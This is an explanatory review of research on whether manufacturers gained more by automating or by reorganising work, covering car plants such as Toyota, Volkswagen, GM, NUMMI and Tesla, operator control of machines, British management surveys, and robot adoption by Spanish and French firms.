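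All six belonged to Japanese companies, four in Japan and two in North America. They may have had other advantages, such as better suppliers or cars that were easier to build, and these could explain the results credited to the lean score. In related work, MacDuffie and Krafcik allowed for several such differences, including the scale of the plant and the age of the car's design, and their basic results held. They had also avoided questions about practices specific to Japan, and six American plants were in the group that beat the average on both measures. So the lean score doesn't just measure Japanese ownership, though it probably still reflects some of those companies' other advantages.

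MacDuffie and Krafcik observed that the companies with the best plants had established lean production first and then automated. They had surveyed each plant only once, so the order was an impression from their visits to the industry rather than something they had tested.

MacDuffie (1995), in *Human Resource Bundles and Manufacturing Performance*, reanalysed the 62 plants with better statistics. He found that team-based work, committed personnel policies (such as extensive training and pay that depended on results) and small buffers predicted productivity and quality better in combination than separately. This is good evidence that the parts of lean production complement one another. It does not show whether lean production and automation do, because he tested interactions only among ways of organising work and controlled for automation.

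### Five years later

A second survey, in 1993 and 1994, did test the combination of machines and work organisation. MacDuffie and Pil (1996), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, found that when plants used robots together with teams, problem-solving groups and a lot of training, productivity and quality improved by more than the sum of the separate effects, as complementarity predicts. They called this "some empirical support" and did not give the size of the extra gain in this paper, so it can't be compared with the two hours in the earlier averages.

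The result may be stronger in the second survey because companies had changed the kind of machines they used. Plants that took part in both surveys had 60% more robots, relative to their capacity, by the second, but the share of steps they automated rose only from 27% to 29%. They mostly replaced fixed machines, which do one task on one model, with reprogrammable robots. An operator can often teach a robot a new weld by moving its tip to the right spot, whereas changing a fixed machine takes an engineer and a lot of money. Workers who understand the process can therefore contribute more when the machine is a robot.

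The relationship between automation and quality also changed. The four-group averages suggest that automation reduced defects in 1989, but MacDuffie and Pil reported almost no association in the first survey, presumably after allowing for other differences between the plants. By 1993, more automation was associated with fewer defects even after such adjustments. MacDuffie and Pil suspected that companies had learned which machines to keep.

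MacDuffie and Pil had seen plants around the world removing equipment. Some machines failed as much as 30% of the time, and plants ran overtime or even a third shift to make up for the failures. At other plants, so many robots worked in one place that they got in each other's way and stood idle for much of the cycle.

Most of the trouble with automation was in final assembly, where workers fit the seats, wiring, windows and hundreds of other parts. Automation clearly saved labour in welding and painting, but in final assembly the extra maintenance work offset the labour that the machines replaced. The average plant automated only about six assembly steps, although assembly employed 60% of its production workers.

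Many plants turned instead to a form of augmentation that MacDuffie and Pil called "automation assist". For example, a powered arm holds a heavy seat in position while a worker bolts it down, or a cart carries tools and parts alongside the moving car so that workers don't have to walk back for them. Engineers and production workers usually developed these devices together inside the plant, and the devices seemed to improve performance a good deal for little money. Workers liked them and gave the carts nicknames such as "line-side limos".

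The second survey gives less support to the idea that mass producers had to reorganise to catch up. MacDuffie and Pil, in *Performance Findings of the International Assembly Plant Study*, reported that the American plants of General Motors, Ford and Chrysler cut their average hours per car from 24.9 to 21.7, while plants in Japan improved only from 16.8 to 16.2. This closed about a third of the gap in five years. The American companies also came close to Japanese quality. Yet MacDuffie and Pil thought many of these gains came from streamlining fairly traditional production, and American plants still had less than half as many robots for their capacity as Japanese ones. Evidently a firm could improve quite fast without many robots or much reorganisation, at least from a poor starting point, though MacDuffie and Pil doubted that it could keep doing so.

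### Toyota and Volkswagen

Toyota used automation sparingly and usually tried to improve how work was organised first. In the 1950s it made small numbers of cars on old American machines, each of which needed its own operator. Its early modifications were often as simple as a switch that stopped a machine when something went wrong, according to *Automation and Its Impact on Productivity and Workers*, Jürgens's history of automation at Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen. The operator no longer had to stand and watch one machine and could look after several. Toyota's aim was to make its workers more flexible, but the change also meant that one worker could do what several had done before.

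Toyota could count on workers' cooperation partly because its regular employees had, in practice, jobs for life. If a machine took over someone's task, the company trained that person for another. But many people on Toyota's lines were temporary employees with little job security, and the pace of work could be punishing.

When Toyota opened its first mass-production plant in the 1960s, it bought American-style single-purpose welding equipment, and soon replaced its rigid welding lines with robots. In 1989 Japanese companies were the heaviest users of automation in the industry, but they used it mostly in welding and painting, where it worked.

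Toyota once tried to automate assembly on a large scale. Facing a shortage of labour and public criticism of factory conditions, it equipped one plant, Tahara, with advanced automation and designed another, Kyushu, around better working conditions and redesigned jobs. It judged Kyushu a success and Tahara a failure, and dismantled Tahara's automation. This comparison is unusually fair because one company tried both approaches, but it covers only two plants and relies on Toyota's own judgement. In 2018 Toyota presented a new assembly hall at its Takaoka plant, with only one robot, as a model for the future.

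Volkswagen went much further, setting out in the early 1980s to automate 25% of the assembly of its Golf and Jetta models in a building at Wolfsburg called Hall 54. Most cars passed through long rows of linked machines, each built for a particular task. The hall missed its targets for productivity and cost. The machines often broke down and were too inflexible to cope as Volkswagen offered more models and options. The company had to restructure the hall after a few years and abandoned the concept in 1997.

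Volkswagen had negotiated the plan to automate Hall 54 with its union. Its employees had little fear of redundancy, and many had completed vocational training and hoped that automation would create skilled jobs for them. Volkswagen had much of what an augmentation-first firm is supposed to have, but the project still failed because the machines were wrong for the product. The failure did not ruin the company. Volkswagen kept about a third of its assembly automated, with more robots and a simpler layout than before, and it remains one of the largest car makers in the world.

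### General Motors

Between 1980 and 1985, General Motors spent over $45 billion on acquisitions and automation, more than the combined stock market value of Toyota and Honda at the time. That total includes the purchase of companies such as Electronic Data Systems and Hughes Aircraft, so it overstates the spending on automation. General Motors' share of the American car market fell from 46% in 1980 to 20% by 2009, when it went bankrupt.

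The Detroit-Hamtramck plant, which opened in 1985 to build Cadillacs and other expensive cars, became the symbol of this strategy. It had about 260 robots. Press reports from the time described robots that painted one another instead of the cars, and lines that stood still while technicians fixed the software.

In the same period General Motors had a very different plant in Fremont, California. It had closed its own factory there in 1982, after years of bitter relations with the workforce. On some days more than a fifth of the workers were absent without an excuse. The site reopened in 1984 as New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI), a joint venture with Toyota, which managed the plant. Toyota rehired the local union's leaders, and 99% of the first assembly workers were former employees of the old factory. NUMMI's productivity and quality were soon comparable to those of Toyota's plants in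 Japan.

NUMMI is strong evidence that the workers had not been the problem, but weaker evidence about automation, because Toyota also brought in new equipment and a car of its own design. Toyota's treatment of workers when business was poor set the plant apart. In 1987 and 1988 the plant ran at less than 65% capacity, but Toyota laid off none of its shop-floor workers. It sent them to training classes, gave them maintenance jobs that outside contractors had been doing, and put some into teams to design the production process for the next model. Union officials responded by suggesting ways to cut costs.

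General Motors had full access to NUMMI and still took about twenty years to adopt its methods throughout the company. One vice president ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make another plant look the same. Some plants installed the cord that lets workers stop the line when they see a fault, but supervisors shouted at the workers who pulled it. At a parts plant in New Jersey, managers asked for suggestions and received many, but had assigned nobody to read them. Workers also had reason to be suspicious. In 1984, while the company was asking its union to accept teams and joint problem-solving, a leaked memo suggested that the company planned to use the new contract to cut jobs.

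This fits the claim that reorganisation is hard to copy. Toyota's workers stopped the line because they trusted that nobody would punish them for it, and General Motors could not gain that trust by buying Toyota's machines. Its managers were also slow to accept that they had a serious competitor, after decades in which weak competition had let them ignore such problems.

Too much automation, though, can't be the main reason General Motors' factories fell behind, because Japanese plants were more automated than American ones in 1989. Wasting money on machines did hurt the company, which could have spent it on better small cars or retraining. But General Motors would have had most of its other troubles even if every robot at Hamtramck had worked.

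Factory labour can explain little of the decline, even on a generous estimate. In 1986 the General Motors plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, needed 31 hours for a standard set of assembly work, against 16 at Toyota's Takaoka plant. In 2007 an hour of labour cost General Motors as much as $73, including pensions and health care for retired workers. At that rate, the 15-hour gap comes to about $1,100 a car. In 2000, General Motors cars sold for about $3,000 less than Toyotas and Hondas of similar size and equipment. Poor assembly caused part of that discount, as did dull designs, poor ride quality and a bad reputation. NUMMI built nearly identical cars for General Motors and Toyota, and buyers paid over 20% more for the ones with a Toyota badge.

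Suppliers mattered more than assembly labour. Purchased parts made up 70% of the company's costs and direct labour only 10%, so a 7% saving on parts would have saved about as much as halving direct labour. General Motors bought parts on short contracts, mainly by price, with several suppliers competing for each one. Toyota kept its suppliers for years, let them design parts to suit their own factories, and helped them when they had problems. Parts from Japanese suppliers had about a tenth as many defects as those from American suppliers. American companies also needed 3.2 million engineering hours to develop a new car in the late 1980s, while Japanese companies needed 1.7 million.

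General Motors' last years before bankruptcy support the same conclusion. In the mid-2000s, according to Assembly Magazine, the six major manufacturers in North America were closer in labour productivity than ever before. A General Motors plant in Oshawa, Ontario, was close behind the most productive assembly plant, which belonged to Ford. Ford was about to close its plant, and General Motors planned to idle Oshawa in 2008. By then General Motors had largely closed the productivity gap that automation was supposed to close, but it still went bankrupt. As MacDuffie and Pil had noted in their reply to critics, an efficient assembly plant doesn't make a company profitable if the rest of the business is inefficient or customers don't want the cars.

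General Motors is therefore a poor test of whether firms that replace workers with machines lose out to competitors. It is a somewhat better example of a firm that bought machines when it needed to change how it designed cars, dealt with suppliers and managed people. Even that description is a little unfair, because the same management that paid for Hamtramck also agreed to NUMMI and invested more than $5 billion in Saturn, a new car division with cooperative labour relations. The company tried both strategies, but for many years it failed to extend the one that worked to the rest of its operations.

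### Tesla's retreat

Tesla made the same kind of mistake in 2017 and 2018, but survived. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had promised that an unusually automated factory, the old NUMMI plant in Fremont, would make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017. Machines struggled with jobs that people find easy, such as picking up soft fibreglass matting and laying it on the battery. By the end of March 2018 Tesla was making only about 2,000 cars a week.

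In April Musk wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that humans were underrated. Tesla tore out a complicated network of conveyors, hired more people and set up an extra assembly line in a large tent, where much more of the work was manual. Weekly output reached 5,000 cars in the last week of June. Musk later said the company had come within weeks of failing. But it earned its first full-year profit in 2020, and its yearly deliveries rose from about 245,000 in 2018 to 1.8 million in 2023, then fell slightly in 2024.

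Tesla had advantages that most firms in its position would lack. Hundreds of thousands of customers had paid deposits and were willing to wait, investors kept funding it, and few rivals sold a comparable electric car. It also corrected the mistake within months. A firm with thin margins and impatient customers might have closed, and few people would now remember it as an example of excessive automation.

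Tesla recovered by putting people back where machines had failed. This did not make it an augmentation-first firm, which would have given those people more skill or authority, and it soon returned to automating. It now casts large sections of the underbody in one piece instead of welding together hundreds of smaller parts. Jürgens points out that this saves less labour than it might seem, because robots were already doing the welding. He thinks Tesla's decision to offer few hardware variants may matter more. Volkswagen's machines in Hall 54 had failed largely because the car came in too many versions, and a company that sells only a few versions may be able to automate work that Volkswagen could not.

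## Did factory machines pay more when operators had more skill and control?

The car plants differed in their machines as well as in how they organised work. The effect of operators' skill and control is clearer when the machines are the same. In most comparisons of this kind, machines run by skilled operators with more control stood idle less or made a wider range of products. It is less certain that the firms earned more, and researchers have hardly studied whether they survived longer.

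### Who deals with a stopped machine

Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990), in *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance*, described two ways to divide the work on computer-controlled machines. Under specialist control, which was more common, operators only ran and watched the machine, and called an engineer when it jammed. Under operator control, they cleared such faults and dealt with most other problems themselves.

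Wall and colleagues followed operators of computer-controlled assembly machines as control of the machines passed from specialists to the operators. After the change, the machines lost less time to stoppages, especially the least predictable ones. The operators also enjoyed the work more and felt under less pressure, despite their new responsibilities. The study compared results before and after the change, so it avoids the usual problem that firms with skilled operators may also have better managers. However, something else could have changed in the same period, and the worst machines had the most room to improve, whatever the cause.

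Unpredictable machines may have gained most because they stop more often, so operators who can clear faults themselves save more time. Suppose a machine stops ten times a shift. If an engineer takes ten minutes to arrive and five to clear each fault, the machine loses 150 minutes. If the operator can clear each fault in six minutes, it loses only 60. A reliable machine that stops once a shift loses 15 minutes with the engineer and six with the operator, and saving nine minutes may not justify the cost of the training.

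Operators may also learn to prevent faults. *Organizational Learning and International Competition* (Lazonick, 1997) describes a new automatic metal-plating machine that kept breaking down at Toyota's Motomachi plant in the mid-1960s. A group of workers listed the possible causes, tested them and found solutions. Adler (1991) pointed out in *Capitalizing on New Manufacturing Technologies* that people can improve a process only if they have some idea of how their equipment works inside. Otherwise they can't tell whether the machine has failed or they have used it wrongly.

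Paul Jackson and Toby Wall studied the assembly machines again in 1991 and concluded that the operators had mostly prevented faults rather than repaired them faster. In a 1992 study of a robotics line, Wall, Jackson and Davids found signs of both. Some of the improvement came at once, as expected from faster repairs, and more followed as the operators learned. If prevention matters this much, a trial of a few weeks will underestimate the benefit of operator control.

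Less downtime doesn't always mean more profit. If an hour of running time is worth $200 to a firm that can sell everything it makes, and operator control saves half an hour a shift but adds $40 a shift in training and wages, the firm gains $60 a shift. A firm with more capacity than orders has no use for the extra half hour and loses the $40, unless it can send people home earlier or do without some of its engineers.

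Specialist control may have been common partly because many firms were in that second position or had reliable machines. But some managers had other reasons to prefer it. Lazonick describes American experiments in the 1970s that had already raised productivity considerably when middle managers and supervisors ended them, because they realised they would lose power if the experiments succeeded. Firms usually responded to poor productivity with more supervision, and American manufacturers went from 4.8 foremen per 100 workers in 1970 to 8.0 in 1980. So we can't assume that firms chose specialist control because it was more profitable.

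### Similar machines in Japan and the United States

Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School made the best-known comparison of firms with similar machines, studying flexible manufacturing systems in the first half of the 1980s. A flexible manufacturing system is a group of computer-controlled machines, joined by equipment that moves parts between them, which a firm can reprogram to make different parts. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Seiko shows that time is money* and Adler reported these averages from his study.

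| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Systems studied | 35 | 60 |
| Time to get a system running | 2.5 to 3 years | 1.25 to 1.75 years |
| Hours of work to get it running | 25,000 | 6,000 |
| Different parts made per system | 10 | 93 |
| New products a year | 1 | 22 |
| Share of capacity used | 52% | 84% |

In Japan the operators were highly skilled engineers who wrote programs for new parts and kept revising existing programs. The team that had developed a system stayed with it long after installation. American managers more often treated a flexible system like a mass-production line. One Midwestern heavy-equipment maker used its system for eight different parts a year and discouraged workers from making changes. The system still raised productivity there, because it lost less time between parts.

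The Japanese advantage was mainly variety. Each Japanese system made about nine times as many kinds of part but, by Lazonick's account of the figures, only about a seventh as many of each in a year. Total output per system was therefore about a third higher. A firm whose customers want something new every few months would gain much more from such a system than a firm that sells the same axle for ten years.

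Operators' skill and control explain only part of the Japanese systems' better results. Jaikumar also pointed to Japan's larger stock of existing machinery and its more competent managers, and the Japanese systems were more automated. At the machine-tool maker Hitachi Seiki, two attempts to develop a flexible system failed between 1972 and 1980. The company then set up a department that brought together machine designers, software engineers and tool designers, and the third attempt succeeded. The reorganisation seems to have been decisive, but it changed how engineers worked together more than what operators could do.

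A larger database casts some doubt on the gap. Tchijov (1989), in *FMS in Use*, analysed 799 flexible systems from 26 countries, including 167 in Japan, and warned that earlier comparisons had relied on small samples. The average number of products per system was almost the same in Japan, the United States, West Germany, Britain and France. Japanese systems were more flexible in some other ways, making smaller batches (104 items on average, against 128 in the United States) and cutting the time to complete an order by more. These figures don't necessarily contradict Jaikumar's, since most of the American systems in the database dated from after 1982, and American firms may have improved. But a ninefold gap in variety was probably not typical of the whole decade.

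Japan was famous for its skilled operators, but Tchijov also found that Japanese firms saved the most labour, cutting the staff needed by a factor of six, compared with 4.7 in the United States and about 2.4 in Britain and West Germany. At one Seiko watch plant, 150 robots did the production work and the 40 employees were engineers who spent their time introducing new models. A firm that replaces thirty machinists with five engineers has given its operators more skill and control, but it has not augmented the machinists. Jaikumar's comparison is good evidence that a firm with flexible machines needs capable people to run them, but it gives little reason to think the firm should keep its existing workers.

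A comparison of two semiconductor factories comes closer to the popular idea of augmentation. Lazonick cites research by Jeffrey Funk on a Mitsubishi factory and an American one with similar equipment. The Mitsubishi factory made four times as many wafers (the discs from which chips are cut) per production worker, and each wafer took a quarter of the time to pass through. Mitsubishi also had fewer support staff per production worker, because production workers did many of the support tasks themselves, so the higher output didn't come from moving work to support staff. The factories may also have differed in other ways, including the difficulty of the chips they made.

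### Committees and real control

Many firms that wanted the benefits of skilled operators changed much less than these Japanese firms. In 1987 Maryellen Kelley and Harvey Brooks surveyed a random sample of American metalworking plants, from aircraft factories to makers of farm equipment. Half had committees in which workers and managers solved problems together. The American Prospect's *New Industrial Culture Journeys Toward Collaboration* (1991) reported that, among plants without a union, those with committees tended to be less efficient, even though the committees seem like a step towards augmentation.

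The survey also found that in plants with both the newest computerised equipment and a committee, operators' jobs were likely to include programming only if there was a union. The American Prospect suggested that in plants without a union, managers set the committee's agenda and kept the important decisions for themselves, such as which technology to buy and whether to close the plant. Workers who fear for their jobs have good reason not to explain how a machine could run with fewer workers.

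This is plausible, and it fits the experience of General Motors, whose workers distrusted the company's offers of teamwork. But the article argued for unions, and there are other explanations. Managers may have set up committees because their plants were already in trouble, in which case the committees didn't cause the inefficiency. Plants whose unions could win programming work for their members may also have differed from other plants in many ways. The survey does show that having a formal committee is a bad measure of how much control operators have.

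For *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity* (1995), Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi visited 26 American steel plants that all used the same steelmaking process. They recorded each production line's technology, work practices and productivity over time. These data are better than those from a survey of 21 industries because production lines that share a process can be compared far more closely.

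Lines with a full system of new practices were substantially more productive than lines with narrow jobs, strict rules and hourly pay under close supervision. The full system included teams, flexible assignments, training in several jobs, job security and a lot of incentive pay. Adopting only one practice had no effect. A team may be unable to solve problems without training, and even trained workers may not want to solve them if their jobs are insecure. MacDuffie similarly found that the parts of lean production worked better together in car plants.

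The steel study is strong evidence about the effects of reorganising work, but it can't show that reorganisation and automation complement each other, because all the lines used much the same machinery.

Ann Bartel, Casey Ichniowski and Kathryn Shaw also studied changes in machinery at American valve makers in *How Does Information Technology Affect Productivity?* (2007). New computer-controlled equipment cut the time needed to set up, run and inspect an order. Plants that bought it shifted towards customised valves, where quick set-up changes are most useful, and began to require more technical and problem-solving skill from operators. This fits the idea that machines and skill are complements, but it doesn't show whether plants that bought the machines without the skill gained less from them, which would be the direct test.

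### British manufacturers over two decades

Most of these studies cover one process or one kind of machine. *The impact of human resource and operational management practices on company productivity* (Birdi, Clegg and Patterson, 2008) tests whether the pattern held more widely, using data on 308 companies over 22 years. Senior managers told interviewers which of seven practices their company used and when it had introduced each one, and the researchers matched the answers to audited accounts.

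Three of the practices concerned people:

- empowerment, which meant passing considerable responsibility for running operations to individuals or teams
- extensive training, which meant offering development to all employees rather than occasional courses for a specific need
- teamwork, in which teams could divide up their own work.

The other four were operational: advanced manufacturing technology (linked computerised equipment such as flexible manufacturing systems), total quality management (continuous improvement, with all staff responsible for quality), just-in-time production and long-term partnerships with suppliers.

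Empowerment and extensive training were each associated with productivity gains of at least 6%, and teamwork strengthened both. None of the operational practices, including the technology, was directly associated with productivity. These results don't clearly show that augmentation-first firms did better, because the firms with advanced technology included both automation-first and augmentation-first firms, and an average of zero could hide gains in one group and losses in the other.

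Birdi and colleagues found some signs that people practices and operational practices complement each other. Many pairs of one people practice and one operational practice went with higher productivity than the two separately would predict. But using all four operational practices together brought no gain, and the combinations did not fully match the predictions of lean production theories. Seven practices also make 21 possible pairs, so we would expect a few to look complementary by chance.

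Birdi and colleagues had estimated the effect of each practice. In *The integration of human resource and operation management practices*, de Menezes, Wood and Gelade (2010) used the same survey to study the practices as a package. They sorted 448 firms into groups with low, medium and high use of all seven. Among the 157 firms with productivity figures, the high-use group was more productive than the medium group, but the medium group was no more productive than the low one.

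Medium-use firms differed from low-use firms mainly in having linked computer equipment and partnerships with suppliers, while high-use firms differed from medium-use firms mainly in empowerment and teamwork. Productivity was higher only in the high-use group, which had added control for workers to its technology. Of the results from these British firms, this one best supports the popular view, but it is fragile. Adding the groups to the statistical model did not improve its fit, and de Menezes and colleagues concluded that a firm's group was not a strong predictor of its productivity.

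They also found that firms that had adopted most of the practices early, about one in eight, were more productive than the rest at the end of the period, even after allowing for their productivity at the start. Another group had matched and even overtaken them in using the practices, but was still less productive. Perhaps reorganisation takes many years to raise productivity, or perhaps the early adopters had better managers all along. The timing of adoption accounted for only 4.2% of the differences in productivity that remained after other factors. If early adopters were as rare among the 157 firms as in the full sample, there were only about 20 of them.

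The two teams disagree about single practices. De Menezes and colleagues thought it misleading to treat empowerment by itself as the best practice, since it may need a clear operational purpose to succeed. The steel study supports them. But the disagreement could be partly about wording, because a manager who reports "empowerment" across a whole company may be describing a broad change that already includes training and teams, whereas a single new practice on a steel line is a small change.

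Research from other countries doesn't settle the matter. In *Enhancing Productivity*, Siebers, Aickelin and colleagues (2008) reviewed ten years of articles on management practices and found that some studies reported higher productivity, some lower and some no difference. They suspected that the results varied partly because of measurement, since researchers define the same practice differently and usually ask only one person in each firm. In one series of studies, "just-in-time" covered 17 practices, from preventive maintenance to workers' flexibility, so nobody could tell which had helped.

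### From productivity to profit and survival

A gain in productivity may go to workers instead of owners. The British studies measured value added, which includes wages as well as profit. A firm might have $10 million of value added, including $6 million in wages and $2 million in profit. If empowerment and training raised value added by 6%, or $600,000, a 10% pay rise for its newly skilled workers would use up the whole gain. The firm would look more productive but earn the same profit.

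Some evidence suggests that owners did gain. Patterson, West and Wall also examined profit in an earlier study from the same British survey series. According to de Menezes and colleagues, that study found that richer jobs and better skills went with increases in both productivity and profit. But Patterson and his co-authors found no sign that these practices were worth more in firms with advanced technology. If that is right, augmentation-first firms did better because they managed people well, and would have gained about as much from doing so with older machines.

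American evidence on profit is mixed. Fullerton, McWatters and Fawson studied 253 manufacturers and found that just-in-time methods raised profitability only when firms combined them with changes in how they managed people. Cappelli and Neumark followed firms over time and found no general link between new work practices and performance, and one practice was associated with lower productivity. Siebers and colleagues report that research on lean producers in Britain, France and Belgium found that lean production did not automatically improve a firm's finances and could make it less flexible in the long run.

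The firms in all these surveys chose their own practices, so selection bias can distort the profit results as much as the productivity results. Wall and colleagues largely avoided this problem by following a change in particular jobs, but they measured something much narrower than profit.

Survival is even harder to study with such data. De Menezes and colleagues needed a complete record of practices for every year from 1980 to 2003, so a company that closed in 1991 could not be in their sample. If half of the firms that automated without reorganising had gone bankrupt in the recession of the early 1990s, the survivors would probably have been the better-run ones, and the surveys would have made automation-first firms look healthier than they were. Augmentation-first firms would also have looked too healthy if some had gone bankrupt from spending too much on training.

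## Did firms that bought industrial robots outgrow those that did not?

In Spain and France, manufacturers that bought industrial robots grew faster than those that did not, while their rivals lost ground. Workers' share of output fell at the firms that bought robots, so the robots had probably taken over some of their tasks. This is evidence against the simplest form of the popular belief, that automating hurts a firm against its competitors. But firms tend to buy robots when demand for their products is already rising, so the robots may not have caused all the growth.

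An industrial robot is a programmable machine that moves on at least three axes, which lets it do jobs such as welding, lifting and packing. Car makers were early and heavy users, and economists have since studied robots across manufacturing.

### Growth in Spain and France

The longest record comes from Spain, where an annual survey covers about 1,900 manufacturers and asks every four years whether they use robots. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) uses the answers from 1990 to 2016 to follow 4,446 firms that had no robots when they joined the survey. Of these, 644 later adopted them.

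The adopters had been larger and more productive from the start. To allow for this, Koch and colleagues compared each firm with its own past and with other firms in its industry. They also estimated each firm's chance of buying robots from its sales, growth, productivity, exports and other features, and gave more weight to firms whose actual choice had been less likely. A firm that didn't buy robots counts as five firms if its estimated chance of buying them was 80%, and as about one if its chance was 5%. This weighting makes buyers and non-buyers similar on the features used in the estimate, though they may still differ in other ways.

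Acemoglu and colleagues compared changes between 2010 and 2015 at their 598 French robot adopters with changes at other firms in the same narrow industry and local area. They adjusted for each firm's initial size and value added per worker.

| Change linked to adopting robots | Spain, within about four years | France, all firms counted equally | France, firms counted by number of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
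| Output (Spain) or value added (France) | +20% to +25% | +20% | +9% |
| Employment | +10% | +11% | +5% |
| Labour's share | −5 to −7 points | −4 points | −3 points |
| Average wage | no clear change | +1% | no clear change |
| Total factor productivity | small gain | +2% | no clear change |

The Spanish figures measure labour's share as wages divided by total production, while the French figures divide wages by value added, so the two are not strictly comparable. The right-hand column mostly covers very large firms, which grew about half as much as the average adopter.

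Spanish firms that adopted robots employed more low-skilled workers as well as more engineers, and they were no more likely than other firms to report large redundancies.

### Why this counts against the simple claim

If automating put firms at a competitive disadvantage, those with robots should have grown more slowly than those without. The fall in labour's share suggests that these firms did automate, and didn't grow only for some other reason, such as a popular new product. Koch and colleagues also studied computer-controlled machine tools, computer-assisted design and systems that link machines through a central computer. All three were associated with higher employment, but only robots were associated with a significant fall in labour's share. Robots, the technology that most clearly replaced labour, were also associated with a larger rise in output than the machine tools or the linked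 systems.

The evidence that adopters became more efficient is weaker than the evidence that they grew. Value added per hour rose by about 10% in France, partly because labour's share fell, but total factor productivity rose by only 2% at the average French adopter. In Spain the gain was 0.4% to 1% for each year a firm used robots. In Koch and colleagues' model, these gains accumulate to roughly 4–10% after ten years, but in a separate estimate they appeared only among exporters. Exporters can spread the fixed cost of robots over more units because they sell to larger markets.

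Small savings can still bring a lot of growth if a firm uses them to lower its prices and customers switch easily. If a price cut of 1% brings in 5% more orders, a firm needs to cut its price by only about 4% to sell 20% more. French exporters that adopted robots lowered their prices. This fits the earlier argument that even "so-so" automation, which barely raises productivity, can put a firm ahead of its competitors.

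The French figures allow a rough estimate of what owners gained, although neither study measured profit directly. Suppose a firm has €10 million of value added and pays €7 million of it in wages. If value added grows by 20% and labour's share falls from 70% to 66%, wages rise to €7.9 million and the remainder rises from €3 million to €4.1 million. The extra €1.1 million a year has to cover the cost of the robots. Baksy, Chandler and Lambert (2025), in *Anatomy of Automation*, cite an estimate by the economist Anders Humlum that adopting robots can cost a typical firm up to 25% of its sales, about half of it for the equipment itself. If the hypothetical firm has sales of €25 million, it might spend €6.3 million and need about six years to earn it back. That would be a reasonable but not exceptional investment, and a firm that grew less than average could lose money on it.

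### How adopters add jobs while their industry loses them

Firms that buy robots can hire more people, even though they need less labour per unit, if they take enough orders from rivals. Suppose an industry sells 10,000 units a year and needs one worker for every ten units. A few firms with 200 of the industry's 1,000 workers buy robots, which cut the labour they need per unit by a fifth. They lower their prices and take orders for 1,000 units from the other firms. Their output rises from 2,000 units to 3,000, and they now need 240 workers.

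| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters' output | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Adopters' workers | 200 | 240 |
| Rivals' output | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| Rivals' workers | 800 | 700 |
| Workers in the industry | 1,000 | 940 |

The adopters need 40 fewer workers for their old orders and 80 more for their new ones, so they hire 40 people. Their rivals lose 100 jobs. The industry as a whole loses 6% of its jobs, but someone who studied only the adopters would conclude that robots create jobs.

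The result depends on where the new orders come from. If lower prices led new customers to order another 750 units, the adopters would need 300 workers in total and the industry would be back at 1,000. If the adopters had instead won the original 1,000 units from foreign firms, their domestic rivals would have lost no orders and the industry would have grown to 1,040 workers.

Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that the French industries lost jobs overall. Their calculation, which counts firms by number of workers, goes as follows.

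1. Adopters employed about 20% of the workers, and robots went with 3.5% more jobs at those firms once the effect of competitors' robots was taken into account. This adds 0.7% to employment in the industry.
2. If robot adopters' share of a firm's markets was ten percentage points higher, the firm had 2.5% fewer jobs. With adopters at 20%, and allowing for the fact that no firm competes with itself, this takes away 3.9%.
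3. The industry therefore loses 3.2% of its jobs.

The size of the loss is uncertain. The estimate of a 3.5% gain at adopters is too imprecise to rule out zero. If every firm counts equally, the estimated gain at adopters is larger and the loss at rivals is smaller, so the same calculation gives an increase of about 0.5%. Weighting firms by their number of workers is right for an industry total, but it makes the result depend heavily on a few very large firms. The calculation also leaves out any jobs that cheaper goods create in other industries.

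In Spain, firms without robots lost about 10% of their jobs, and slightly more of their output, when the share of industry sales made by robot users rose from zero to half. Koch and colleagues repeated the test using the number of robots installed in each industry instead, and the losses were too small to distinguish from zero. So robot users probably took business from their rivals, but nobody knows precisely how much.

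If they did, competition worked in the opposite direction from the popular claim. The firms that suffered were those that had not bought robots.

### Did the robots cause the growth?

Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023) pose the most serious challenge to these results in *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*. They used customs records to identify 859 robot importers among 57,110 French manufacturers between 1994 and 2013. In a simple comparison, firms had 23% more sales and 11% more jobs after first importing robots, in line with the earlier results.

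In the year-by-year comparison, however, adopters had already been growing faster than other firms for five years before their first robot arrived. Afterwards, their lead in employment gradually shrank and their sales changed little, but value added per worker grew faster. We would expect this pattern if strong demand had led firms both to expand and to automate.

To separate the two causes, Bonfiglioli and colleagues looked for firms that had good reason to automate regardless of demand. They counted a firm as highly exposed to robots if many of its workers had jobs that robots could do, such as welding, and if other firms in its industry already had many robots. Exposure was associated with job losses. Annual job growth fell by 0.36 percentage points more at firms with many replaceable jobs than at firms with few, when comparing an industry well suited to robots with one poorly suited to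 them. On the same comparison, value added per worker grew about 1.2 points a year faster, while sales did not clearly change.

However, the same pattern appeared among firms that never imported a robot, which made up more than 98% of the sample. Some may have bought robots from French dealers, but robots were rare enough that most probably had none. So the estimate may partly reflect something else that happened to firms with many welders and assemblers. When Bonfiglioli and colleagues used American data to measure which industries suited robots, the job losses disappeared and exposed firms had much higher sales. They thought these industry categories were too broad to rule out the influence of demand.

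The Spanish study may have the same problem. Koch and colleagues checked whether firms were already growing unusually fast in the survey four years before they reported using robots. Without adjustment for selection, future adopters' output was already about 7% higher than expected. After the reweighting, the estimate was still about 7%, but it was less precise and no longer statistically significant. Koch and colleagues took this as a sign that they had dealt with selection, but it could also mean that they had too little data to detect a remaining head start.

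Some of the 20% to 25% growth in Spain was therefore probably due to demand. But Bonfiglioli and colleagues' results don't support the punishment claim either. They found that firms with more exposure to robots had fewer workers and no clear loss of sales, which could easily mean higher profits. They mainly dispute the idea that robots create jobs.

### Machines other than robots

Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2021), in *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?*, reached a more positive conclusion about French manufacturing between 1995 and 2017. They studied industrial machinery in general, from conveyors to robotic arms. Robots are a tiny part of this, accounting for less than 0.3% of total equipment spending in one estimate the paper cites.

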